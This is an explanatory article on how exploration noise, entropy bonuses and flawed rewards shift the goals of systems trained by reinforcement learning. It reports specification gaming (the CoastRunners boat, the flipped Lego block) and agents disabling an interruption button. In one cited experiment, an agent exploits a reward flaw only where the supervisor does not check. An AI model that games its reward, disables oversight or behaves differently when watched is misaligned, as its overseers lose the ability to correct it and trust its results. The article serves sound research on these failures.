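# How exploration noise and specification gaming shift the goals of systems trained by reinforcement learning

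## What it means for a trained system's goals to drift

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use this method to train game players and robot controllers, and it is now a standard stage in making large language models. Designers only have to score the results, which is often much easier than showing the system how to do the task. But the algorithm works from the score alone, and a score can miss part of what the designers wanted.

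Objective drift occurs when a system's effective goal moves away from the designers' intended objective during training. Roughly, the intended objective is the outcome the designers want, and the effective goal is the outcome that best predicts what the system does. Drift can come from a slightly wrong reward or from the randomness that training adds so that the system tries new things. The mechanics of a single training cycle explain most of how this happens.

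### One cycle of training

Training changes the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for its adjustable numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the textbook task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The situation is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The possible actions are pushing the cart left or right, and the reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track.

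Each training cycle starts with the current policy attempting the task repeatedly. Each sampled attempt is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a game score, a test suite or a learned model of human preferences, gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm then estimates how to change the policy's parameters, θ, to raise the average reward, takes one small step in that direction, and collects new rollouts with the updated policy. *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization in OpenAI's teaching material, warns that the "loss" reported by the software does not measure performance and can keep falling while the policy gets worse. The number to watch is average reward, which reflects only what the grader measures.

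The direction of the step is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log π(τ; θ) ]

Here J(θ) is the average reward under the current policy, τ is a rollout drawn from that policy, R(τ) is its total reward, and log π(τ; θ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as θ changes, and E is an average over rollouts. For each sampled rollout, the formula takes the change to θ that would make that rollout more likely and weights it by the reward, so rewarded rollouts become more likely.

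Most implementations first subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the expected reward, so that below-average rollouts become less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If one response out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the weights before any rescaling are +0.75 for that response and −0.25 for each of the others.

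Lambert explains that, for language models, one prompt and one completion usually make up a whole rollout, and the reward applies to the completion as a unit. So if a response reaches the right answer through a dubious shortcut, the update strengthens the shortcut along with everything else in the response.

The average in the formula is taken over rollouts that the current policy produces. Behaviour that never appears in a sample contributes no term, so training never directly reinforces it, though its probability can still change indirectly because all behaviours share the same θ. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every permitted finite completion some positive probability, but many are so improbable that finite sampling will in effect never produce them. A completion with a probability of one in ten thousand has about a 90% chance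 of not appearing in a thousand samples.

Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest that much of this training strengthens abilities the model already had. On a hard graph-colouring task, the model they studied most closely answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, against 12% for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100%. Across six model comparisons, questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes, although on a few tasks it kept an advantage at every number of attempts tested. The same pattern ought to hold for undesirable solutions, but Wu and colleagues tested only correct ones.

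### Exploration noise

A policy that always took its favoured action would gather no evidence about the others. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent that sees little of its environment makes poor decisions, while one that keeps exploring gives up reward it could have had. Exploration noise is the randomness that trainers accept or add so that the policy tries other actions.

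The simplest form of exploration noise is a random action at a fixed rate, ε. With probability 1 − ε the system takes the action it currently rates highest, and with probability ε it picks any action at random, however much better the highest-rated one looks. In a worked example with two actions and ε = 0.1 in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the lower-rated action gets probability 0.05 whether the estimated rewards are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. Boltzmann exploration, which bases the probabilities on the estimated rewards, gives that action almost no probability in the first case and 0.45 in the second. If ε stays constant, the system also keeps taking random actions after it has learned the best ones. Trainers can avoid this by shrinking ε to zero over time.

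When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, trainers commonly add Gaussian (normally distributed) noise to the chosen value. Parameter noise instead changes the policy's parameters θ at random and runs the changed policy for a while. This produces a consistent deviation over many steps, rather than the jitter that action noise produces.

Language models already generate text by sampling, and the usual way to control the randomness is the sampling temperature, T. At each step the network gives a score to every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary, and the probability of choosing a token is proportional to exp(score / T). If two tokens differ in score by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at T = 1, and about 2.7 times as likely at T = 2. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, so the model samples rarer continuations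 more often.

An entropy bonus, by contrast, changes what training maximises. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is zero when one option is certain. The trainer adds a small multiple of it to the reward, which rewards the policy for staying random. Trainers do this because policies tend to narrow. According to *SCOPE-RL* (2025), entropy under GRPO often falls throughout training, and exploration ends too early. However, token-level entropy is an imperfect guide to variety in behaviour, because it also reflects variety in wording. Wu and colleagues found trained models whose average uncertainty per token had gone up while their final answers had become more concentrated.

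### KL divergence, and what it leaves out

Trainers also need a way to say how far a policy has moved from where it began. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outputs y,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over samples from p, of the log of the ratio of each sample's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If p is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and q is a fair coin, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives about 0.51, so the order matters.

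In training, p is the current policy and q is a reference model, usually the starting point. A KL penalty subtracts β · KL(p‖q) from the average reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, which limits how much it can change to increase reward.

KL divergence measures how much a policy's output probabilities have changed from the reference model's, but not the direction of the change, so it is not a measure of objective drift. A policy can change a lot by getting better at what its designers want. A small change may be enough for it to pick up a harmful shortcut if the reference model already produced that shortcut occasionally.

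The word "drift" has at least two other uses in current work. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) uses "policy drift" for a gap that opens between the distribution a policy samples from and the one the update assumes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) examines whether a finished model abandons its instructions over thirty steps of a simulated task, with no training involved.

### Objective, reward and effective goal

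OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what is now the standard example of a reward that departs from its purpose. OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The intended objective was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The specified reward, the number that training computed and increased, was the game's score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the system raced.

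The trained boat turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute the boat-racing example to badly designed reward shaping, meaning extra rewards on the way to a goal, whereas OpenAI describes the points as the game's own scoring. On either account, the learning algorithm worked correctly and the reward was at fault. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that small errors in a reward matter more as algorithms improve, because a weaker algorithm may miss a loophole and end up closer to the intended behaviour.

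Researchers who work on language models usually call specification gaming "reward hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training that shifts probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy reward but serve the true objective worse. Formal definitions differ in how much worse the result has to be.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. Training never rewarded a wrong order, and the agent did well by following an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, despite receiving negative reward that it could observe.

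A second experiment used a small grid game in which agents earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. The first group's failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which experiments with the platform game CoinRun also showed.

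Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and related terms for reward hacking. It seems better for anyone running or auditing training to distinguish the two, since they show up differently in training. Gaming of a flawed reward happens during training, so someone who reads the rollouts may see it, and further training tends to entrench it. Misgeneralisation can leave no sign in the training record, because the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same actions until the situation changes. Correcting the reward doesn't fix misgeneralisation, but training in more varied situations may, as it did in the grid game.

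### Two routes from noise to drift

Exploration noise can change which policy scores best, even when the reward is correct. Suppose the shortest path for a delivery robot runs beside a drop, and training makes one step in ten random. The policy with the highest average reward may well keep away from the edge, even though the path along the edge would score higher without the noise. Whether the robot still takes the detour once the random moves stop depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy learning estimates the value of behaviour as carried out, including the noise, whereas off-policy learning can estimate the value of a different policy, such as the noise-free one.

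Noise can also lead to gaming, but only if the reward is flawed. A random deviation produces one rollout that games the grader. The grader scores it highly, the update makes such rollouts more likely, and each one in the next batch strengthens the behaviour again. Once gaming is the favoured behaviour, it no longer depends on the noise that uncovered it, and lowering the temperature would probably make it more consistent.

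Neither exploration noise nor specification gaming, by itself, establishes that a system's goal has changed. Attributing a goal to a system here means making a claim about its behaviour across situations, including ones unlike training, and that claim needs its own evidence. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. They don't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it, and they note that several goals may fit the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That objection has some force against claims about what a system really wants, but less against comparisons of what different goals predict. If two candidate goals would lead to different actions in some situation, one can put the system in that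 situation and observe which action it takes.

Nobody disputes that the boat gamed its reward, but this doesn't settle whether it had acquired a goal or whether it would have gamed its reward in other games. Its behavior fits both "hit as many targets as possible" and "circle in this lagoon". Moving the targets out of the lagoon would have helped to tell these apart, but OpenAI's post reports no such test.

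## Working out what exploration noise does to the objective

The textbook version of the delivery robot beside a drop is cliff walking, a small grid puzzle. A modest amount of noise reverses the ranking of its routes.

The grid is twelve squares wide and four high. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares in between are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every move, except that stepping into the cliff loses it 100 points and sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. The route one row further from the cliff takes 15, and the route along the top row takes 17.

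Suppose that one move in ten is random, with all four directions equally likely. Each of the ten steps along the edge then carries a 2.5% chance of a random move into the cliff. The chance of falling during a crossing is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, so falls lower the edge route's average return by more than 22 points. Walking one row higher lowers the return by 2 points, but an agent that steps back up after a slip then falls only if two consecutive random moves go down, which has a probability of about 0.06% at each step.

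By the same rough arithmetic, the edge is the better route only when fewer than about 0.75% of moves are random. Even 1% noise, which a trainer might well regard as negligible, is enough to make the detour better. The effect depends on the noise rate multiplied by the reward lost in a mistake, and here a mistake loses 50 times as much reward as the detour.

*On-Policy Learning*, part of an online textbook, gives figures for a similar reversal in another small task. In the starting situation, going right is best when 20% of actions are random (estimated value 9.27, against 7.90 for going up), but going up is best when 10% are random (13.95, against 13.04 for going right).

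### What the algorithm averages over

Two classic algorithms, Sarsa (on-policy) and Q-learning (off-policy), learn different routes. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move they shift that estimate towards a target:

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a), taken over all actions a

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent takes next, random or not. Some of those actions lead over the cliff, so falls lower the estimates for squares along the edge. Q-learning instead computes its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action from s′ onwards. A fall lowers its estimate for moving down at the edge, but not for walking along the edge.

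With ε fixed at 0.1, Sarsa learns to take the detour, while Q-learning learns to walk along the cliff edge. Q-learning earns less reward during training because random moves keep sending its agent over the cliff. Someone who compared the two runs on training reward alone would choose Sarsa, even though Q-learning's policy is better once the noise stops.

A separate evaluation without noise avoids this mistake. In the continuous-control experiments in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) paused every 10,000 steps to run 20 episodes without noise. For their Atari games, they reported the exploring policy's performance, so the two sets of scores measure different things.

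### Whisky, off switches and modified actions

In cliff walking, Q-learning is the better choice if the trainer plans to switch the noise off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a gridworld where the noise persists and Q-learning does worse. The agent has to reach a gold coin worth 50 points. On the way it can drink whisky worth 5 points, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it mostly moves at random and takes much longer to reach the coin.

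Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning. The one with the Q-learning update drank the whisky, because Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. The one with the Sarsa update walked around the whisky. For this test, the researchers left out A2C, a policy-gradient method that explores by sampling from its own policy and so has no ε for the whisky to raise.

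The contrast depended on how many consecutive steps of reward Rainbow used in each update, a setting few people would think of as relevant to safety. Rainbow normally uses several. With three, the Q-learning version also soon learned to avoid the whisky, presumably because the recorded rewards then reflected some of the random wandering. Leike and colleagues had to reduce the number to one to get purely off-policy behaviour.

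A human override, like a random move, can make an agent's executed action differ from the one its policy chose. In a second gridworld, the route to the goal passes through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. Stepping on a button disables the interruptions but makes the route longer. The reward favours pressing the button, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone. A2C learned to press it, and Rainbow did not.

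Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted this difference. Their paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised (MIRI, 2016), defines a safely interruptible agent as, roughly, one that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that a simple change gives it to Sarsa.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an algorithm disregards changes to its actions or adapts to them depends on the quantity it converges to, not on whether it is off-policy or on-policy. They describe any such change, whether from exploration noise, a worn motor or a supervisor's override, by a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in situation s given its whole policy π.

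Sarsa is the clearest example, because it can be extended to modified actions in two ways. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that the agent executes, while "virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the policy and ignores any modification. Both are on-policy, but virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt also tested an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those with the highest total reward. Their results on slightly adapted versions of the two gridworlds were as follows.

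| Algorithm | What the update relies on | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Next action drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward only | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as its designers would want in both tasks, because each one either accounts for interference or doesn't. A designer can avoid this limitation by choosing which action the training code records. If the code records the action the agent executed, Q-learning disregards the interference. If it records the action the policy proposed, Q-learning treats the interference as part of the environment and learns to account for it. Leike and colleagues had to change their code because Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions only when its updates used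 the executed action. An auditor who wants to know how a system will respond to overrides should therefore check which action the training code records.

A third experiment by Langlois and Everitt shows how far adaptation can go. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. In 10% of episodes, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose.

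Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in simulation, but their attempts in reality were aborted. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy completed the task honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. All 100 training runs gave these results. The stated rewards imply an average reward per episode of −2.6 for the first two algorithms, 0.6 for empirical Sarsa and 2.7 for the evolution strategy, compared with 1.8 for an honest policy. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the overseer.

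Policy-gradient methods, which include the usual algorithms for language models, optimise the average reward of what the system does. Leike and colleagues say that these methods, like Sarsa, are not safely interruptible without modification, and A2C's use of the button is consistent with this. It therefore seems reasonable to expect policy-gradient methods to adapt rather than be indifferent, though the evidence comes from very small tasks.

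### How noise flattens the objective

For parameter noise, Plappert and colleagues drew one Gaussian change to θ per episode. On-policy training with such noise no longer maximises the average reward J(θ), but the average of J over a cloud of parameters around θ:

J_σ(θ) = E[ J(θ + z) ], with each component of z drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

For small noise, a second-order expansion shows how this differs from J:

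J(θ + z) ≈ J(θ) + z · ∇J(θ) + ½ zᵀHz

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how J curves around θ. When we average over z, the middle term vanishes because z has mean zero. In the last term, the average of zᵢzⱼ is σ² when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of H remain. Their sum is the trace:

J_σ(θ) ≈ J(θ) + (σ²/2) · tr H(θ)

At the top of a peak the curvature is negative, so noise lowers the peak, and it lowers a sharper peak more. A sharp peak represents a policy that scores well only if its parameters are almost exactly right.

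Suppose there is a single parameter and the reward has two bell-shaped peaks, far apart. One has height 10 and width (standard deviation) 0.2, and the other has height 8 and width 1. Under noise of standard deviation σ, the average reward at the top of a peak of height h and width w is h · w / √(w² + σ²). With σ = 0.5, the smoothed heights are about 3.7 and 7.2, so training on the smoothed objective favours the lower peak. It favours the higher peak only when σ is below about 0.155.

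The trace approximation gives a close value of 7.0 for the broad peak but a useless −21 for the sharp one, because it works only when the noise is small compared with the peak's width. Extra parameters strengthen the effect, since each adds its own curvature to the trace. If each peak were as wide in a second parameter as in the first, the smoothed heights would be about 6.4 for the broad peak and 1.4 for the sharp one.

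Parameter noise doesn't produce this smoothing in every algorithm. In their off-policy experiments, Plappert and colleagues used the perturbed policy only to collect data and trained the unperturbed network on that data. They also adjusted σ during training to keep the resulting change in behaviour near a target size, so the amount of smoothing varied in their on-policy runs.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, studied how action noise changes the shape of the objective. They trained simulated walking robots with different fixed amounts of Gaussian action noise, then evaluated them without noise. On two robots, Hopper and Walker, policies trained with more noise earned 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a third, HalfCheetah, the amount of noise made little difference to the final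 reward. It seems clear that the benefit depends on the task, though Ahmed and colleagues caution that using five random seeds limits fine comparisons.

They also describe a way to measure curvature by evaluating the reward at θ + αd and θ − αd, where d is a random direction and α is a small step size. The two changes in reward from its value at θ add up to approximately α² · dᵀHd, which gives the curvature along d. They used this method on models with hundreds of parameters and warn that random directions are likely to miss important ones in larger models. For a large network, it is probably simpler to run the policy with and without the noise and compare the average rewards. The difference is how much the noise lowers the average reward at θ, but this comparison can't be used to find a better policy elsewhere.

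### What an entropy bonus pays for

In a single decision with rewards r(a) and an entropy bonus of weight T, the trainer maximises

Σ p(a) r(a) − T Σ p(a) log p(a)

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) equal to a common constant λ gives r(a) − T(log p(a) + 1) = λ, and therefore

p(a) ∝ exp( r(a) / T )

The weight T works like a sampling temperature. While T is above zero, the optimal policy is random, and further training will not make it less random.

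In this formula, the best action's probability depends heavily on the number of alternatives. Suppose that one action is worth 1, twenty others are worth 0.8, and T is 0.1. The best action is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as any single alternative, but with twenty alternatives its probability is only 1 / (1 + 20e⁻²), or about 27%. The average reward is about 0.85, whereas always taking the best action would earn 1. The random policy still scores higher than the deterministic one on the combined objective, about 1.13 compared with 1, because the bonus is larger than the lost reward.

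In tasks with several steps, the entropy bonus can do more damage because an agent may head for situations where acting randomly loses little reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a minimal example. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1. At the start, any negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. From the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. From the bad state, every action earns −1.

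An entropy bonus with weight 1 makes the bad state look better than the good one, even though the good state offers a reward of 1 and the bad state can only give −1. In the bad state every action is equally good, so the agent can spread its choices over a range of length 2, which has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. In the good state it has to stay within a range of length 0.2, which has an entropy of log 0.2, or about −1.61. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities.) Adding entropy to reward gives about −0.3 for the bad state and −0.6 for the good one, ignoring a small discount.

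Zhang and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a leading algorithm with an entropy bonus, on this task, and its policy settled on actions that lead to the bad state. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), their example of an algorithm that doesn't maximise entropy, learned the right choice. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any state in any task with continuous actions, one can insert extra states that make the entropy-maximising policy follow any chosen distribution at that state, without changing which policy has the highest true reward. Doing this throughout the task can make the entropy-maximising policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task. The theorem concerns tasks built for this purpose, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have such a structure.

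Simulations provide some evidence that SAC's entropy bonus hurts performance on certain tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It quickly learned to fly the quadrotor with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics. In three other environments, including Hopper, SAC did much better than PPO. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

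A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They trained SAC with two value estimates, one with the entropy bonus and one without, and used the second wherever the two disagreed strongly. This mostly corrected the vehicle's steering and the quadrotor's flight. They don't propose it as a practical algorithm because it requires comparing the estimates across the whole range of actions in each situation, which is unrealistic when there are many dimensions.

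### Bonuses for novelty and progress

Some trainers reward the agent for finding new things. A common scheme trains a second model to predict the agent's next observation and adds a bonus proportional to the prediction error. The bonus is meant to make the agent explore unfamiliar places and move on once they are familiar.

The standard counterexample is the noisy television. Suppose a maze contains a screen showing random static. The model soon learns to predict the corridors, and the bonus for walking through them falls towards zero. It cannot learn to predict the static, so the bonus for watching the screen stays the same. If that bonus is 0.05 per step and the reward for finding the exit is 1, an agent that watches the screen for a whole 100-step episode receives a total of 5. This is specification gaming, and the exploration method itself added the loophole to the reward.

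An exploration bonus that shrinks with repetition is safer. If the agent receives a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation, the average bonus per visit goes to zero, and the task reward eventually dominates. But this only works if the agent recognises situations it has seen before. If it counts each frame of static on a television as a new situation, it receives the full bonus every time.

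Designers also add bonuses for progress, known as shaping rewards, and here there is an exact condition for when they are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it is a difference in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. When the discounted shaping rewards are added up over an episode of N steps, every intermediate potential cancels, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which no policy can change because it depends only on where the agent started.

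Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward, except rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the task. An entropy bonus is one of these other changes because it depends on the policy's probabilities and not only on the situations the agent passes through.

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld version of the boat race that illustrates the condition. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction. It can earn just as much by moving back and forth over a single arrow as by sailing round the track, and both A2C and Rainbow learned to move back and forth. Leike and colleagues point out that this reward is not potential-based. If it were, the boat would lose as many points by leaving the square backwards as it had gained by entering it (taking γ = 1).

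However, a full lap would then earn no reward either, because the boat would finish at the potential it started from. Potential-based shaping can guide a system towards behaviour that already earns reward, but the designer still has to reward the laps themselves. If a time limit ends an episode when the potential isn't zero, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) rewards the agent for ending in a high-potential state.

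The cancellation holds for every rollout, including noisy ones. So potential-based shaping doesn't create new problems for a noisy learner, but it can't remove the cliff-walking effect either.

### Can the trainer reduce the noise at the end?

The effects of exploration noise can fade as the noise is reduced. In cliff walking, both Sarsa and Q-learning end up with the edge route if ε shrinks gradually to zero. In the single decision with twenty alternatives and an entropy bonus, the probability of the best action rises from 27% at T = 0.1 to 73% at T = 0.05 and almost 100% at T = 0.01. Even in the misleading example of Zhang and colleagues, the agent ends up with the right policy once the bonus weight falls below about 0.87, provided that it still visits the good state often enough to learn its value.

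The best experimental support comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who used a five-by-five grid with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They computed the gradient exactly to eliminate sampling error. Without an entropy bonus, about 25% of random starting points led to the smaller reward, but none did with a bonus that decayed during training. The noise had connected two solutions that were otherwise separated by a region of poor policies.

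But this result depends on noise favouring the better solution. In the two-peak example, noise favours the broad peak, but the sharp one is higher. A policy that has climbed the broad peak under heavy noise is still at a local maximum at every lower noise level, so reducing the noise leaves it at a height of 8 with no upward path to the sharp peak's height of 10. Small lookup tables don't have this problem, because the algorithm can keep revisiting every situation and correcting every estimate. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to avoid it, and the agent collects less evidence about the alternatives as the noise falls.

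The policy may also come to rely on the noise. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, an agent picks one of two boxes, and an opponent puts the reward in the box the agent seems least likely to choose. The best strategy is to choose at random. Without its noise, Rainbow's policy always picks a single action, so it learned to walk upwards into a wall until an exploratory move pushed it left or right. This worked reasonably well early on but became a poor strategy as ε shrank towards its final value of 0.01. A2C, which can represent a random policy directly, solved the task almost optimally.

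So reducing the noise is a reasonable default, but the schedule isn't by itself evidence that the effect has gone. In cliff walking, even a final ε of 0.01 would still slightly favour the detour. Choosing a schedule belongs under countermeasures and requires evaluating the system at the noise level it will face in use.

### Is robustness to noise a good thing?

The effect may also be useful. Real motors are imprecise, so a delivery robot that keeps away from a drop seems preferable to one that relies on never slipping. A policy on a broad peak should also lose less performance from small errors in its parameters, such as those from compressing a network to fit cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues accept that maximising entropy can make policies more robust, and they object to it only for tasks that need precise actions.

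This argument is strongest when the noise in training resembles the disturbances in use. Most motors don't err by making uniformly random moves, and a policy can learn to tolerate such moves without tolerating other disturbances. Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow agents to walk around a lake of lava, then shifted the gap between the lava by one square. Both agents had explored with noise throughout training, and both did very badly, averaging −78.5 and −72.5. In some runs, the agent walked straight into the lava. The noise had largely faded by the end of training, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of sustained noise.

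Designers who want caution can put it in the objective. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) replaces the average reward with −(1/κ) log E[exp(−κR)], where R is the total reward of an episode and a larger positive κ means more caution. For small κ, this is roughly the mean of R minus κ/2 times the variance of R. In the paper's investment simulation, higher values of κ gave a narrower spread of returns with a lower mean, as intended.

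Nass and colleagues note that exploring by varying the policy's parameters makes the rewards more variable, so a cautious objective penalises exploration along with real risk. In a one-parameter example, their cautious update always reduced exploration, which may end the search too early.

The off switch is the strongest reason for hesitation. A designer who wants a system to allow for its own random errors probably doesn't want it to allow for a supervisor's interventions in the same way. The algorithms in Langlois and Everitt's experiments could not distinguish errors from interventions, and the same two algorithms avoided the whisky and disabled the switch.

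## Finding where the reward departs from the intention

Evaluating a system without its exploration noise won't reveal a mistake in the reward, because the evaluation normally uses the same reward. Designers need a separate review to find such mistakes, and they can do most of it before training starts.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, leaving the bottom face pointing upwards.

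The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, but the designers wanted the red block on top of the blue one. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping the red block raises its bottom face to the same height as stacking would, with much less skill. A reviewer could have found this by taking two real blocks and asking what else would produce a high reward.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions rule out flipping, but they are much easier to think of after seeing the flip.

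The same question applies to the evaluator and the simulator. In another example, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person scoring it believed it was holding the object. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the designers had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

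Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. It compares the specified (proxy) reward with a true reward, an idealised score for the intended objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's average total reward. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

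Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot's policy is a fixed choice of rooms, this is harmless, because no choice scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the true rewards are 1 and 2.

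Omitting the kitchen from the proxy is no longer harmless once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, and another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, with rewards of 0.5 and 0, even though their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this almost always happens if we consider all stochastic policies in any environment with finitely many situations and actions. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

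The proof relies on the fact that average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. Each reward function increases fastest in one direction in the space of these visit counts. If the directions for two reward functions differ, some small change in the counts raises one reward and lowers the other, and training can make that change when all stochastic policies are available.

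The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic apart from some exploration, because both sets leave room to vary the policy in every direction.

Restricting the system to a finite list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues published a theorem that every such list has a proxy that is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem, which fails when the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. This is always the case with two policies, and two non-trivial rewards must rank them either the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite ways, which makes the proxy hackable. With three policies, the true rewards might be 3, 2 and 1 and the proxy rewards 2, 1 and 1. This proxy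 gives the last two policies the same reward but never reverses a ranking.

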